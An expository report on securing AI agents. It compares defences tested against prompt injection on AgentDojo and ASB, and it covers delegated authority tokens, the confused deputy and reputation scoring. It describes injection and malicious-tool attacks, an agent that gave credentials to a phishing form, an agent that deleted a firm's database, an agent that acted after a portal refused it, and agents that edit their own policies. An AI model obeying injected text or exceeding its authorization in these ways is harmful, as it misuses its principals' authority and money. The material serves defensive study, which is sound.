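Its developers tested it against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. AgentDojo supplied 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases, 144 of them in banking. The developers also used part of Agent Security Bench (ASB), with 51 tasks and 2,040 attack cases.

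| Benchmark and defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 88.7% | 73.8% | 17.0% |
| AgentDojo, Progent | 87.6% | 77.7% | 0.6% |
| AgentDojo, APEX | 86.6% | 80.3% | 0% |
| ASB, no defence | 88.2% | 71.2% | 59.8% |
| ASB, Progent | 52.9% | 47.2% | 14.3% |
| ASB, APEX | 90.2% | 85.1% | 0% |

On AgentDojo, both systems stopped nearly every attack with little loss of completed work. On ASB, where the attacks add malicious tools, Progent let one attack in seven through and lost a good deal of ordinary work. The comparison may be unfair to Progent, because APEX's developers ran it, used the inexpensive DeepSeek-V4-Flash model throughout, and counted any request for human approval as a refusal.

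On each of six benchmarks, at most 0.56% of attacks succeeded against APEX. The developers also made 629 attempts using attacks that adapt to the defence, and none succeeded, though the true success rate for attacks of the same kind could still be as high as about 0.5%.

### What APEX's soundness theorem assumes

APEX also comes with a soundness proof, which shows that, if five assumptions hold, only effects authorised by the user's task take place.

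- The contract is faithful. It permits nothing that the task does not authorise at the time of the action, and it includes any limits on repeated or cumulative actions.
- The receipts accurately record what the agent called and what came back, and the scripts run correctly. The content that came back may still be false.
- Where several pieces of evidence could fit a clause, the model picks the right one.
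- Every outside effect passes through the check before it takes place.
- Repairs and new plans preserve the contract and the history of what has already happened.

Much of the difficulty is in producing a faithful contract, because a language model has to write it from a request in ordinary language. When the developers replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GLM-5.2 in the defence, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed under attack fell from 80.3% to 71.5%. On SkillInject, a benchmark of malicious add-on instructions, the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 2.8%. The defence also assumes that every effect passes through the check. This is the old reference-monitor requirement, and Toyoda and colleagues' results suggest that many real systems don't meet it.

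The theorem does not guarantee that APEX will stop the altered-invoice fraud. If the contract takes the account number from the supplier record and the record is right, APEX refuses the payment. But if the firm told its agent to use the account on the invoice, a faithful contract permits the payment, and the money goes to the fraudster even though all the theorem's assumptions hold. APEX's developers exclude such harm from their threat model and regard it as a gap in what the user authorised, which a separate policy for that task has to fill.

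### Actions nobody listed

An agent will eventually attempt something that no rule mentions. Default deny prevents damage in these cases by blocking any action that isn't explicitly allowed. At PocketOS, a policy allowing only what the agent's task required would have blocked the database deletion, as long as the request had to pass through the policy check.

Oswal and Cadeddu answer the objection that nobody can list every type of action in advance by letting an operator add types as agents attempt them. When their system refuses an action of an unknown type, the action appears on the operator's screen, and the operator decides whether to define that type. The system keeps one entry per type instead of one per attempt, because a refused agent may retry endlessly and fill the log. It stores only the names of the parameters, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep.

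This works for a payment agent, which uses a handful of action types. But a coding agent can write and run a new program, and the command that starts the program reveals little about its effects. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a system developed largely at Google DeepMind and Google, therefore classifies commands by their effects. It reduces each command to basic actions from a set of 11, such as reading, copying or uploading a file, and applies the rules to those actions.

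### Harm assembled from permitted steps

The payment policy above limits each payment to 50,000 euros. An agent that owes 90,000 can split the sum into two payments of 45,000, and the policy permits both. The steps can also look unrelated. Reading a private file and posting to a shared channel may each be fine, but an agent that does both may have published the file.

The usual solution is to have the rules take earlier actions into account. Schneider's own example is a monitor with two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", which blocks sending messages once a file has been read. For payments, the engine can keep a running total per supplier per day and deny any payment that would push the total over the limit. The total has to cover the whole firm, because otherwise two agents could each pay a supplier 45,000 and together exceed the limit.

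Tether keeps its memory in labels attached to the data. In Sistla and colleagues' example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether permits the first upload but refuses the second, because the "sensitive" label moved with the copied data. To be safe, Tether assumes that a program that reads one file and then writes another has passed data between them, even when it has not. Schneider had noted that monitors can restrict information flow only in this way, by enforcing something stricter than the intended policy.

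On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether stopped every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks that break no rule about the flow of data, and attacks that use systems Tether can't trace, such as a database, although Tether can block access to those systems altogether. Sistla and colleagues don't report how much work the agents completed.

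APEX has also worked against attacks that combine harmless-looking add-ons. In SCR-Bench, a set of 667 such attacks, 86.2% succeeded against an undefended agent and none succeeded against APEX. But memory helps only with combinations that somebody has described, whether in a running total, a label or a contract.

### Facts that change between check and use

A policy engine checks a rule's condition before the action takes place. The condition can change in the interval, which security engineers call the gap between time of check and time of use. Suppose the engine approves a payment at ten in the morning, and the payment program looks up the supplier's account when it sends the day's batch at four. If someone changes the record at noon, the money goes to an account that the engine never checked.

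The firm can close most of this gap by having the engine approve exact values. If the engine approves 48,000 euros to a particular account number, the payment program must send that amount to that account or request a new decision. The program can also repeat the check immediately before sending.

Tether deals with the problem by first running each command on a disposable copy of the file system and holding back any outgoing network requests. It examines what the command did, then either makes the changes permanent and releases the requests, or discards both. Because the rules apply to observed effects, there is no need to predict them. A bank transfer can't be tested on a copy, but a gateway can hold the request until the decision is made.

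An agent's permission can also lapse. Oswal and Cadeddu's system consults a kill switch at every authorization, so an operator can stop an agent's next action without waiting for its credentials to expire. Many firms check less often. In a survey of 202 IT and security decision-makers reported by TechInformed, only 34% said that they evaluate authorization when an agent attempts a specific action, while 38% said they rely on periodic reviews and 21% on standing permissions. The research firm EMA prepared the survey for Cequence Security, which sells security products for agents. Under a quarterly review, an agent can keep using a permission for up to three months after the reason for it has gone.

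Some facts change quickly. A supplier's bank account may be genuine at 10 a.m. and under a criminal's control by 4 p.m., and no record at the paying firm will show the change. An independent party can sign a statement that such a fact holds, but the statement can also become outdated.

### Rules so strict that work stops

A policy that forbids all payments prevents fraud but also blocks legitimate payments. Schneider points out that a monitor can always enforce a policy by enforcing a stricter one, even one that permits no executions at all. Security results therefore mean little unless they are reported alongside how much work the agent completed.

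APEX's developers tested a defence called Tool Filter, which has a model pick the tools a task needs and hides the rest from the agent. On AgentDojo it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.0% to 0.2%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 88.7% to 21.7%, a drop of about three quarters.

Defenders of rules answer that a refusal needn't end the task. Switching off APEX's repair and replanning cut the share of ASB tasks completed under attack from 85.1% to 62.2%, while successful attacks stayed at zero. Repair and replanning therefore prevented most of the loss without relaxing the rules. But repair has limits. An ambiguous request may produce a contract that is too narrow, and a request such as "do everything on the list in this email" can't be turned into a contract beforehand, because the user has left the decisions to whoever wrote the email.

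### Few firms rely on explicit permissions

Firms seem to use such rules less than their stated views suggest. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reported in October 2026 on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, the least common answer. "Guardrails", which the article uses to mean instructions and constraints built into the AI itself, was among the most common.

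Respondents could choose only two answers, so the other three quarters may well have explicit permissions but rank something else higher. The article doesn't name the survey's sponsor. Its only outside commentator is Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at Illumio. Illumio sells software that restricts connections between systems, so it has an interest in persuading firms to restrict more.

His explanation is still plausible. He says it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. Firms plan to tighten its permissions once they understand it better, but rarely do. He advises them to start with the agent that can reach their most sensitive data, list the three or four things it needs to do, and limit it to those. For the payment agent, the list could be as short as reading invoices, reading supplier records and making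 payments. That list would still allow the payment to the fraudster unless it also specified which accounts the agent may pay.

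## Identity and delegated authority

A rule that lets the payments agent pay suppliers works only if the gateway can verify that a request comes from that agent, and if someone authorized to spend the firm's money gave the agent the job. Firms already meet both conditions for their staff with logins, roles and signing limits. These controls are harder to apply to agents because agents write their own requests, keep working after the person who instructed them has gone home, and delegate parts of the work to other agents.

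### Identity, authentication, authorization and accountability

An agent's identity is the name a system uses for it, together with the facts recorded under that name, such as who owns the agent and which model it runs. Authentication establishes that a request comes from the holder of that identity, usually by checking a secret or a digital signature. Authorization determines whether that requester may do what it asks. Accountability means somebody can trace an action to a person or organisation that must answer for it, by explaining it, repairing the damage or paying.

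Any of the four can hold while another fails. A thief with a stolen password passes authentication under someone else's identity. Railway accepted the request that deleted PocketOS's database, although nobody at PocketOS wanted the deletion. Because the Medicare portal refused the OpenAI agent, the agent had no authorization for what it did next, but OpenAI was still accountable for it.

Accountability cannot stop at the agent. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, a study of data-sharing networks from the Korea Trade Network, Lee and Lee (2026) point out that an agent has no legal personality and that its operator can create and destroy it at will. The contract binds two organisations, but the program that handles the data may be three delegation steps away from either. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) adds that firms can give employees wide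 discretion because supervision, professional duties and the fear of dismissal or a lawsuit restrain them. Software has no career to lose, so most of those restraints are missing when a firm gives an agent an employee's permissions.

### One request from user to bank

Suppose Anna manages the firm's supplier payments. She instructs the payments agent, which passes each transfer to a sub-agent, a second agent that does one part of the work. The sub-agent sends the request to the bank. At each handover the sender should issue a token, here a signed digital record of what the recipient may do.

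| Handover | Who asked | Who acts | For what | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna to payments agent | Anna, for the firm | Payments agent | Supplier invoices in this week's batch, up to 50,000 euros each | Friday evening |
| Payments agent to transfer agent | Anna, for the firm | Transfer agent, instructed by the payments agent | One invoice: 48,000 euros to one account | One hour |
| Transfer agent to bank | Anna, for the firm | Transfer agent, with the earlier tokens attached | The same transfer, once | Five minutes |

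Anna's name stays in every token, so the bank's record leads back to a person. The permission shrinks at each step, because nobody should be able to pass on more authority than they have. Shajari gives an exact version of this condition. Authority *A* is contained in authority *B* if *A* is no more permissive than *B* in any respect, which implies that every request *q* that *A* allows is also one that *B* allows:

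{*q* : *q* satisfies *A*} ⊆ {*q* : *q* satisfies *B*}.

The words "in any respect" make the test strict. A token that lowers the limit from 50,000 to 10,000 euros but lasts a week longer than the original fails it, because it allows payments in that extra week that the original did not.

The bank also needs evidence that the chain is genuine, because a transfer agent that could write its own history could invent Anna's request. Lee and Lee propose a chain of signatures that starts from a key issued by a trusted component at the customer's end, so that no agent can forge the source of its authority. They have not tested this part of their design. They also acknowledge that limiting a sub-agent's authority does not stop the agent above it from passing on data that the sub-agent should not have.

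Letting the agent use Anna's own login is simpler, but the firm then loses most of what the tokens record. The bank's log shows that Anna made the payment, but not whether she typed the account number or an agent copied it. The agent can also do everything else Anna can, such as change supplier records or run the payroll. Her login does not expire on Friday, and the firm cannot shut out the agent without shutting out Anna. If two managers must approve large payments and agents hold both logins, the second approval no longer involves a second person. SC Media therefore recommends that each agent have its own identity and a defined owner instead of inheriting a user's broad access.

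### Credentials that last too long

An agent can also give away the credentials it holds. Okta's *Phishing the agent* (2026) describes a test in which a form on a mock website asked an agent for an email address. The agent supplied the address and, without being asked, a password, a key for another service and a GitHub access token.

Okta sells identity management, and the agent ran on an "uncensored" model, one without the usual safety restrictions, so the test shows why a credential's lifetime matters but not how often a mainstream product would do the same. According to IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*, Okta's researchers advise firms to limit what agents can reach and to avoid long-lived tokens. Okta's *Securing agentic AI* warns that an intruder who compromises an agent with broad, rarely changed credentials can enter and leave whenever they want.

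A token that covers one payment and expires in five minutes is much less useful to a thief than a broader, longer-lived one. But until it expires, it may work as well for the thief as for the transfer agent. The bank can prevent this by requiring whoever presents the token to prove they hold the agent's private key.

### Roles and attributes

Once a system has identified a requester, it has to determine what that requester may do. Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles and assigns roles to people and programs. A requester may carry out an action if at least one of its roles includes that action. The firm might create a role called "supplier payments" that includes reading invoices and making transfers, then give it to the payments agent. Auditors like this because they can list everyone who holds a role. But a role covers all actions of one kind, so a firm that wants different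 limits for different suppliers, amounts and times of day has to keep creating roles.

Attribute-based access control grants or denies each request based on facts about the requester, the action, the resource and the circumstances. The amount rule in the firm's payment policy works this way, since it checks the sum and whether the goods have arrived. The firm could add a condition on the requester, for example that the agent belongs to the accounts department.

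A role in this sense differs from a role in a prompt. Shajari notes that a model told to act as a research analyst may still be able to construct a valid order and send it to a broker. The prompt influences what the model proposes, but the access-control system determines what reaches the broker. A resource may also allow more than the account owner does. For example, a broker may extend a large line of credit to an account whose owner has forbidden the agent to borrow.

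### The confused deputy

Role-based and attribute-based systems share a weakness that Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write there. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

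The compiler was a deputy, a program that acts for others with authority of its own. It worked as its programmers intended, and nobody broke into anything, but it used its authority for the wrong party. It wrote statistics for the company and debugging output for the customer, and when it sent the operating system a file name, nothing in the request showed which of them it was writing for.

Stricter authentication or a role check would not have helped, because the compiler was correctly identified and its role permitted the write. The compiler could have checked the customer's permissions before opening the file, but then every such program would have to repeat the operating system's checks correctly, and permissions could change between the check and the write.

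A language model agent is in the compiler's position whenever it reads text from outsiders while holding authority from its principal. In prompt injection, an outsider's text contains an instruction, and the agent uses its principal's authority to carry it out. The altered invoice works the same way without any hidden instruction. The fraudster, who has no right to spend the firm's money, supplies only an account number, and the agent uses the firm's authority to pay it.

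### How capabilities answer the problem

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and grants a specific right over it. The customer must give the compiler a capability to write to the output file, instead of just a file name, and the compiler uses it to write the debugging output. To write the statistics, the compiler uses a separate capability supplied by the company. The customer has no capability for the billing file and cannot make one, so the customer cannot use the compiler to damage that file.

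The same idea works for payments. Suppose the purchasing department takes the supplier's account from its own records when it places an order, and issues a capability for a single payment of up to 48,000 euros into that account. When the invoice arrives, the agent presents this capability to the payment gateway. The gateway pays only the account specified in the capability, so the agent can't pay a different account listed on the invoice, even if it treats that account as the supplier's.

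Developers have begun to build such systems for agents, and Shajari describes two. At the start of a task, CapScope uses trusted input to set an upper limit on authority. It then gives each agent its own capabilities outside the text the model reads, and checks every tool call against them. PORTICO issues temporary capabilities tied to the phase of the task that justifies them.

Some measurements support the principle of leaving an agent without the means to act. Lee and Lee cite tests of a proxy for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. When only the prompt restricted the agents, 48.5% to 68.5% of test cases led to an unauthorised tool call. A list of permitted tools in the prompt reduced the range to 4.0% to 37.0%. When the proxy hid the forbidden tools, the rate was zero. The tests covered which tools an agent could reach, but not the harder case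 in which it needs a tool for some purposes and must not use it for others.

Capabilities help least in that harder case. The compiler's programmers could write code that always used the customer's capability for debugging output and the company's for statistics, but a language model chooses among its capabilities while it runs, and text it reads can influence the choice. An agent that holds capabilities to pay 40 suppliers could still follow instructions in a forged email and pay the wrong one. The firm can reduce the danger by giving the agent one capability at a time, but then some other program has to decide which one the agent needs.

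Capabilities also require some administrative work. In the simplest designs, whoever holds the token can use it, so a leaked capability is as dangerous as a leaked password, within its narrower scope. A firm can withdraw a capability only if it has arranged for the resource to check whether the capability is still valid. A capability may not record who asked for the action, so a firm that wants accountability has to add that information. These measures don't catch mistakes by the person or program that issued the capability.

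### Fatmi's argument against identity-centred control

Fatmi (2026) argues in *Faramesh* that systems built around identity cannot authorise an agent's individual actions, however well a firm runs them. These systems include identity and access management (a firm's logins and permissions), role-based access control, and Zero Trust, which keeps rechecking users and devices instead of trusting everything inside the company network. The argument has six premises.

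1. An identity-centred system decides from three inputs: the requester, the resource and the permission or role.
2. Those inputs do not describe the particular action or the state of affairs at that moment. Two very different actions under the same permission therefore get the same answer.
3. An agent keeps one identity while the content of its actions changes from call to call.
4. Once the agent holds valid credentials, it can do anything that its identity permits without passing another check.
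5. The system logs who had access but not the exact action, policy and circumstances behind each decision. Nobody can later work out whether a stricter policy would have stopped the action.
6. When the policy service is unavailable, a stored token may keep working, so the system fails open.

Fatmi concludes that there must be a separate check between the agent and every outside effect. Identity systems remain necessary for authentication, broad access control and separating networks, but they cannot provide this check. Zero Trust cannot either, because it still evaluates users and sessions.

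The argument depends on the first four premises. They apply to a payments agent with standing permission to make transfers, because that permission covers both genuine and fraudulent payments. The other two add requirements of a different kind. A system could stop every wrong payment without being able to replay its old decisions, and whether a stored token is still valid after a failure depends on how long the firm lets it last.

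The first premise is too broad. It describes role-based control well, but an attribute-based system can take the amount, the recipient and the time of day as inputs. Fatmi describes the policy language Cedar as working with static requesters, actions and resources, yet a Cedar request can carry such details as context. Fatmi replies that anyone who extends an identity system until it evaluates individual actions has rebuilt the same check under another name. This makes the conclusion partly true by definition, because any identity-based system that succeeds no longer counts as identity-centred. Even so, a successful login at nine o'clock does not establish that a particular payment at four should be allowed.

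Fatmi's own system, also called Faramesh, translates each proposed action into a standard form, so that an action looks the same however the model worded it. It evaluates this form together with the policy and the current state, and returns "permit", "defer" or "deny". If it returns "permit", it also issues a signed approval tied to a hash of the action, a short code that changes if anything in the action changes. The program that carries out actions rejects any action without a matching approval.

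In Fatmi's tests, all 10,000 direct calls to a tool failed, as did all 10,000 attempts to reuse an approval for a different action and all 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy. The median decision took 2.2 milliseconds. The tests ran on one Apple computer with test programs built to demand the approval, so they show that the mechanism works when the receiving end cooperates. Fatmi also reports 99.93% coverage in normal operation, a measure that falls with every execution that lacks a valid approval. Fatmi attributes the missing 0.07% to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, but the figure fits poorly with a claim that nothing can bypass the check.

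### Credentials for a single transaction

Supporters of capabilities can reject Fatmi's fourth premise, which assumes that a credential permits a whole class of actions, as a login does. A capability can permit just one payment to one account. Fatmi comes close to accepting this, advising in the implementation notes that credentials, tokens or capabilities be issued only after a "permit" decision and limited to the authorised action. The two positions then differ mainly in terminology.

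A single-transaction token carries the idea furthest. Shajari describes one design. The authorization service collects the details that matter, such as the agent, the action, the account, the amount and the system in which the action will run. It puts them in a fixed order and computes a hash:

*d* = Hash(Canonicalize(*m*)),

where *m* stands for those details. The token carries *d*. Just before the payment takes effect, the enforcement point computes the hash again from the details in front of it and refuses the payment if the two values differ. If the service approved 48,000 euros to one account, nobody can use the token to pay another account or a larger sum. Shajari's prototype does not include this mechanism, though Faramesh uses a similar one.

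Choosing which details to include in an action's standard form takes some care. Faramesh treats a second identical action as a duplicate and blocks it unless the policy allows repeats. This prevents an agent that retries after a slow response from paying the same invoice twice. But two genuine monthly payments of 500 euros to the same supplier would also look identical if the standard form left out the invoice number and the date.

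Such a token addresses the second and fourth premises because it permits only one particular action. It does not ensure that the approved details are correct. If the account number was already wrong when the service approved the payment, the token permits payment only to the wrong account. The same is true of signed payment mandates, which let a customer approve a purchase in a form that merchants and banks can check.

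### Authority that changes while the agent works

Another reply to Fatmi is to keep authorization tied to the agent but review it continually. Lee and Lee contrast data-sharing networks that verify an agent's credential once, on admission, with their own design, which evaluates the sharing agreement again at each action. Ending the agreement then ends the agent's authority, provided that every decision checks whether the agreement is still in force. Their prototype evaluates the agreement in a separate program, outside the standard network software.

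A single check at the start becomes outdated, as permissions do when firms review them only periodically. Shajari gives an example from the security organisation OWASP in which a purchase goes through on an old token after the user's spending limit has fallen.

Shajari's own system, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), goes beyond changes to limits and policies by also reducing an agent's authority when the evidence for that authority no longer fits the circumstances. ACCA works in five steps.

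1. The principal sets a ceiling that the agent's authority may never exceed.
2. The system collects evidence about the agent, such as test results, and asks two separate questions about each item. Is it still valid, meaning genuine and in date? And does it apply to present conditions? A test in calm markets remains a valid test during a crash, but it no longer applies.
3. Evidence that passes both tests supports claims such as "this agent can trade safely without supervision".
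4. The principal's policy converts the supported claims into the agent's current authority, within the ceiling.
5. Whenever that authority changes, a version number goes up. An approval issued under an older version is no longer good, and the agent has to ask again.

Shajari tested the system on an open-source trading program connected to a simulated broker. The principal's ceiling was 30,000 dollars per order, and under normal conditions the policy let the agent place live orders of up to 10,000 dollars by itself. The test then switched the market to conditions the evidence did not cover. The agent did not change, but its limit fell to 1,000 dollars and it could only propose simulated trades for a person to approve. When the market returned to normal, the system restored the agent's authority.

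In a related test, the agent obtained approval for an order before the market changed and tried to use that approval afterwards. The gateway rejected the order, and no call reached the broker. As a control, Shajari changed the colour theme of a dashboard, which rightly had no effect on the agent's authority. Given the same evidence, a principal with a cautious policy ended up with the 1,000-dollar limit and no live trading, while one with a bolder policy allowed live orders of up to 5,000 dollars. The principal therefore still has to decide how much risk to accept, though evidence informs that decision.

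These scripted tests checked whether the program follows its design. The scripts signalled the market change, which a real system would have to detect, and nobody attacked the system. The gateway compared version numbers only before sending an order to the broker. Shajari acknowledges that if authority was reduced a moment later, a real broker would still execute the order unless it checked the version too.

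ACCA nevertheless shows that identity-based control can continue after login. It also separates general authority from individual approval, much as Fatmi demands. In one of Shajari's examples, an agent may place orders of up to 10,000 dollars, but an order for 8,000 must wait because the compliance department has not cleared it. Continuous review of this kind is older than language model agents. Shajari traces it to research on usage control, which concerns whether someone already using a resource may keep using it.

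### Agents that change their own permissions

Every scheme so far assumes that someone other than the agent decides what the agent may do. That assumption weakens when companies use agents to draft the policies and data descriptions that later bind agents, a problem Lee and Lee call the authorship hazard. Their remedy lets an agent draft a policy but not publish it. Publishing requires a signed approval, which only a separate approval service can issue, after a person has reviewed the draft.

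This closes the direct route, but an agent can still influence what the person approves. Lee and Lee wrote 90 small edits to a sample agreement in advance and evaluated each on 344,512 requests. Without any filter, 75 of the edits changed what the agreement permitted or required. Six of the edits left the policy's wording unchanged and only relabelled how sensitive a data field was. All six changed who could do what, and a program that compared the old and new policy texts let them through. Lee and Lee would also send such relabelling to human review, but they have not yet built the register this requires.

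Supplier records raise the same problem for the payments agent. If the firm's rule lets the agent pay only the account in the supplier record, whoever can edit the record can decide whom the agent may pay. An agent with permission to edit records and make payments could read "we have changed banks" in a forged letter, update the record and make a payment that satisfies the rule. Accountants have long kept these two jobs apart for human staff. For agents, the firm needs to give these jobs to separate identities and make sure one cannot instruct the other.

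### Standards in 2026

Agents from different companies need common formats to recognise each other's tokens, and these formats are still being developed. Lee and Lee cite a position paper in which the International Data Spaces Association, an industry body, says that no agreed specification yet governs delegation by agents at the scale of organisations.

Shajari surveys current work on agent identity and authorization. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper in 2026 that treats agents' changing identity and authorization as an emerging problem for standards. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, a draft called *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* covers agent identity, information about delegation and ways to reduce an agent's privileges while it runs. Another draft, the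 *Agent Action Decision Protocol*, separates an agent's standing permission from the decision on a specific action with specific values, which takes account of budgets, approvals and emergency stops. This draft is an individual submission, and an IETF draft is not a standard until the organisation adopts and approves it.

Some components are more developed. SPIFFE gives running programs identities that other systems can verify, and the Model Context Protocol specifies how to authorise access to restricted tool servers over the web. The OpenID project AuthZEN standardises how an enforcement point requests a decision from a policy engine, and is developing versions for agents. These components help systems agree on who is making a request and exchange a decision about it, but they do not supply the facts needed to decide well.

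### The right agent and the wrong account

In the altered-invoice fraud, every identity check can succeed and the bank can still send the money to the fraudster. The payments agent is what it claims to be, Anna did instruct it, the transfer agent's token grants less authority than the one before it, and the bank can verify each signature back to Anna.

A single-transaction token prevents anyone from changing the account after approval, but this fraudster changed it earlier, on the invoice. If the purchasing department issued a capability from its own records before the fraud began, the agent cannot pay the fraudster, unless someone had already altered those records so that the capability names the fraudster's account. Continuous authorization can stop a pending payment, but only if a sign of the fraud, such as a call from the supplier or a warning from the bank, arrives in time.

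After the money has gone, the delegation records show that Anna asked for the payment, which agent made it and, if the firm gave separate identities to separate jobs, who last changed the supplier's account. If Anna had shared her login instead, the firm would know only that somebody or something had used her password. Separate identities also let the firm build a history for each agent, which others can use to judge its reliability.

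## Trust and reputation

A firm can use an agent's history to decide what the agent may do next, and other firms that deal with the agent may want to see that history too. A reputation summarizes an agent's past conduct so that others can decide whether to rely on the agent, much as buyers use star ratings to choose a seller online.

### Belief, decision, trustworthiness and zero trust

Trust is one party's willingness to rely on another, given what it believes about the other's likely conduct. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) separates the belief in this definition from the decision to rely. The belief comes in degrees, but Anna, who manages the firm's supplier payments, must either let the agent make a payment or stop it. How strong her belief must be for her to allow the payment depends on what she could gain or lose and on how much risk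 she accepts. *Principles of trust for MAS* (Falcone, 1998) describes such a decision as a bet.

*Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (Marsh, 1994), an earlier attempt to build trust into software, similarly separates an agent's general trust in another agent from its trust in that agent in a particular situation. The agent cooperates if its trust in the situation exceeds a threshold based on risk and competence. Marsh tested the scheme on simple simulated agents and offered it as a tool for discussing trust clearly, not as a final account of it.

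The economist Oliver Williamson argued that in commerce the word "trust" adds nothing to a calculation of risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that the word would be redundant if trust were only a probability, but say the probability has to be based on something. For example, a father worried about the boy walking his daughter home asks about the boy's character because his estimate of the risk depends on it.

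The reasons behind an estimate of reliability also affect how to respond to it. Suppose two suppliers' agents each deliver 90% of orders on time. One fails when its software crashes, while the other drops orders whenever it gets a better offer. A backup system would help with the crashes, and a contractual penalty would help with the dropped orders. Castelfranchi and Falcone therefore distinguish competence from willingness. It is unclear what willingness means for a language model, but *Trust* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2020) holds that people can trust tools and technologies as well as other people.

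A party is trustworthy if it is actually competent and willing to do what others rely on it for. A firm can misjudge this by distrusting a reliable agent or relying on a bad one. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, follow the philosopher Onora O'Neill in describing the aim as trusting only those who deserve it.

A company that uses "zero trust", a network design that checks requests even from inside the company's network, still has to trust many things, including the program that does the checking. That program could use an agent's reputation as one of its inputs.

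### From a record to a probability

The beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002, turns a record into an estimate. It counts undertakings, which are things the agent was supposed to do and which somebody can check afterwards. If the agent kept *k* undertakings and broke *b*, its expected reliability is

(*k* + 1) / (*k* + *b* + 2).

The formula follows from two assumptions. The agent keeps each undertaking with the same unknown probability *p*, and before anyone sees its record, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The probability of a record with *k* kept and *b* broken undertakings is then proportional to *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ᵇ. Averaging *p* over all its possible values, with these probabilities as weights, gives

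∫ *p*ᵏ⁺¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ d*p* / ∫ *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ᵇ d*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*k* + *b* + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The weighted values of *p* form a beta distribution, which gives the system its name.

An agent with no record gets an estimate of 0.5, and keeping one promise raises it to 0.67. If the payments agent has sent 98 payments to the right account and 2 to the wrong one, its expected reliability is 99/102, or about 0.971. The estimate is still quite uncertain after 100 payments. Under the same assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the agent's true reliability lies between about 0.93 and 0.99.

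### How good the record has to be

Whether 0.971 is good enough depends on the stakes. Suppose relying on the agent gains *G* if things go well and loses *L* if they do not. The expected result is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive only if

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Paying the 48,000-euro invoice early earns a 200-euro discount, so the reliability threshold is 48,000/48,200, or about 0.996. An agent with a reliability of 0.971 falls below the threshold, and letting that agent pay early would lose about 1,218 euros on average.

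An agent that has never failed needs at least 240 successes to pass this threshold. The number required without failures is the possible loss divided by the gain, rounded down if necessary. Here each failure adds another 240 required successes, so an agent with two failures needs 720. If the possible loss were 2,000 euros instead of 48,000, an agent with no failures would need only ten successes.

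In these figures, a loss of 48,000 euros counts as exactly 240 times as bad as missing a 200-euro discount. A firm that could not survive the loss should demand more cases. The figures also start from even odds for an unknown agent. A firm that already knew that nearly all such agents were reliable could start higher and need fewer cases, but it would then be relying on its knowledge of other agents.

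### Whether the next case is like the last ones

The formula also assumes that past and future cases are alike. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) makes this assumption explicit by giving each agent a fixed type. The agent treats everyone the same way, and rewards and penalties do not affect its trustworthiness. The paper acknowledges that real parties may change their behaviour and gives this as one reason to keep updating the estimate.

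The assumption fails for the altered invoice even if the agent never changes. Suppose the agent has made 240 correct payments, all on genuine invoices. This record is good evidence that the agent copies account numbers accurately, but it provides no evidence of what the agent does with a fraudulent number, because the agent has never received one.

The agent's record of 240 correct payments is also little evidence that it checks account numbers. If one invoice in 10,000 carries a fraudster's account number, an agent that never checks would still make 240 correct payments in a row about 97.6% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent that checks perfectly.

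For an invoice about which the firm knows nothing unusual, paying early is a good bet even without checks if fraud is this rare, since 0.9999 is well above the threshold. But this invoice has a new account number, and fraud is far more common among such invoices. The firm should therefore estimate the agent's reliability from earlier invoices with new account numbers, of which it may have only a handful.

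The firm can create the missing cases by sending the agent test invoices with altered account numbers, then count how many it catches. The results will be useful only if the tests resemble real frauds. A fraudster who learns what the tests look like can try something else.

### Buying a good record

A firm's own payment logs describe real payments, but when strangers supply the ratings, one person may submit many of them. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, one party can use many fake identities, called Sybils, except under unrealistic assumptions.

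ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party controls. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May. More than 170,000 agents had registered, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service.

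| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
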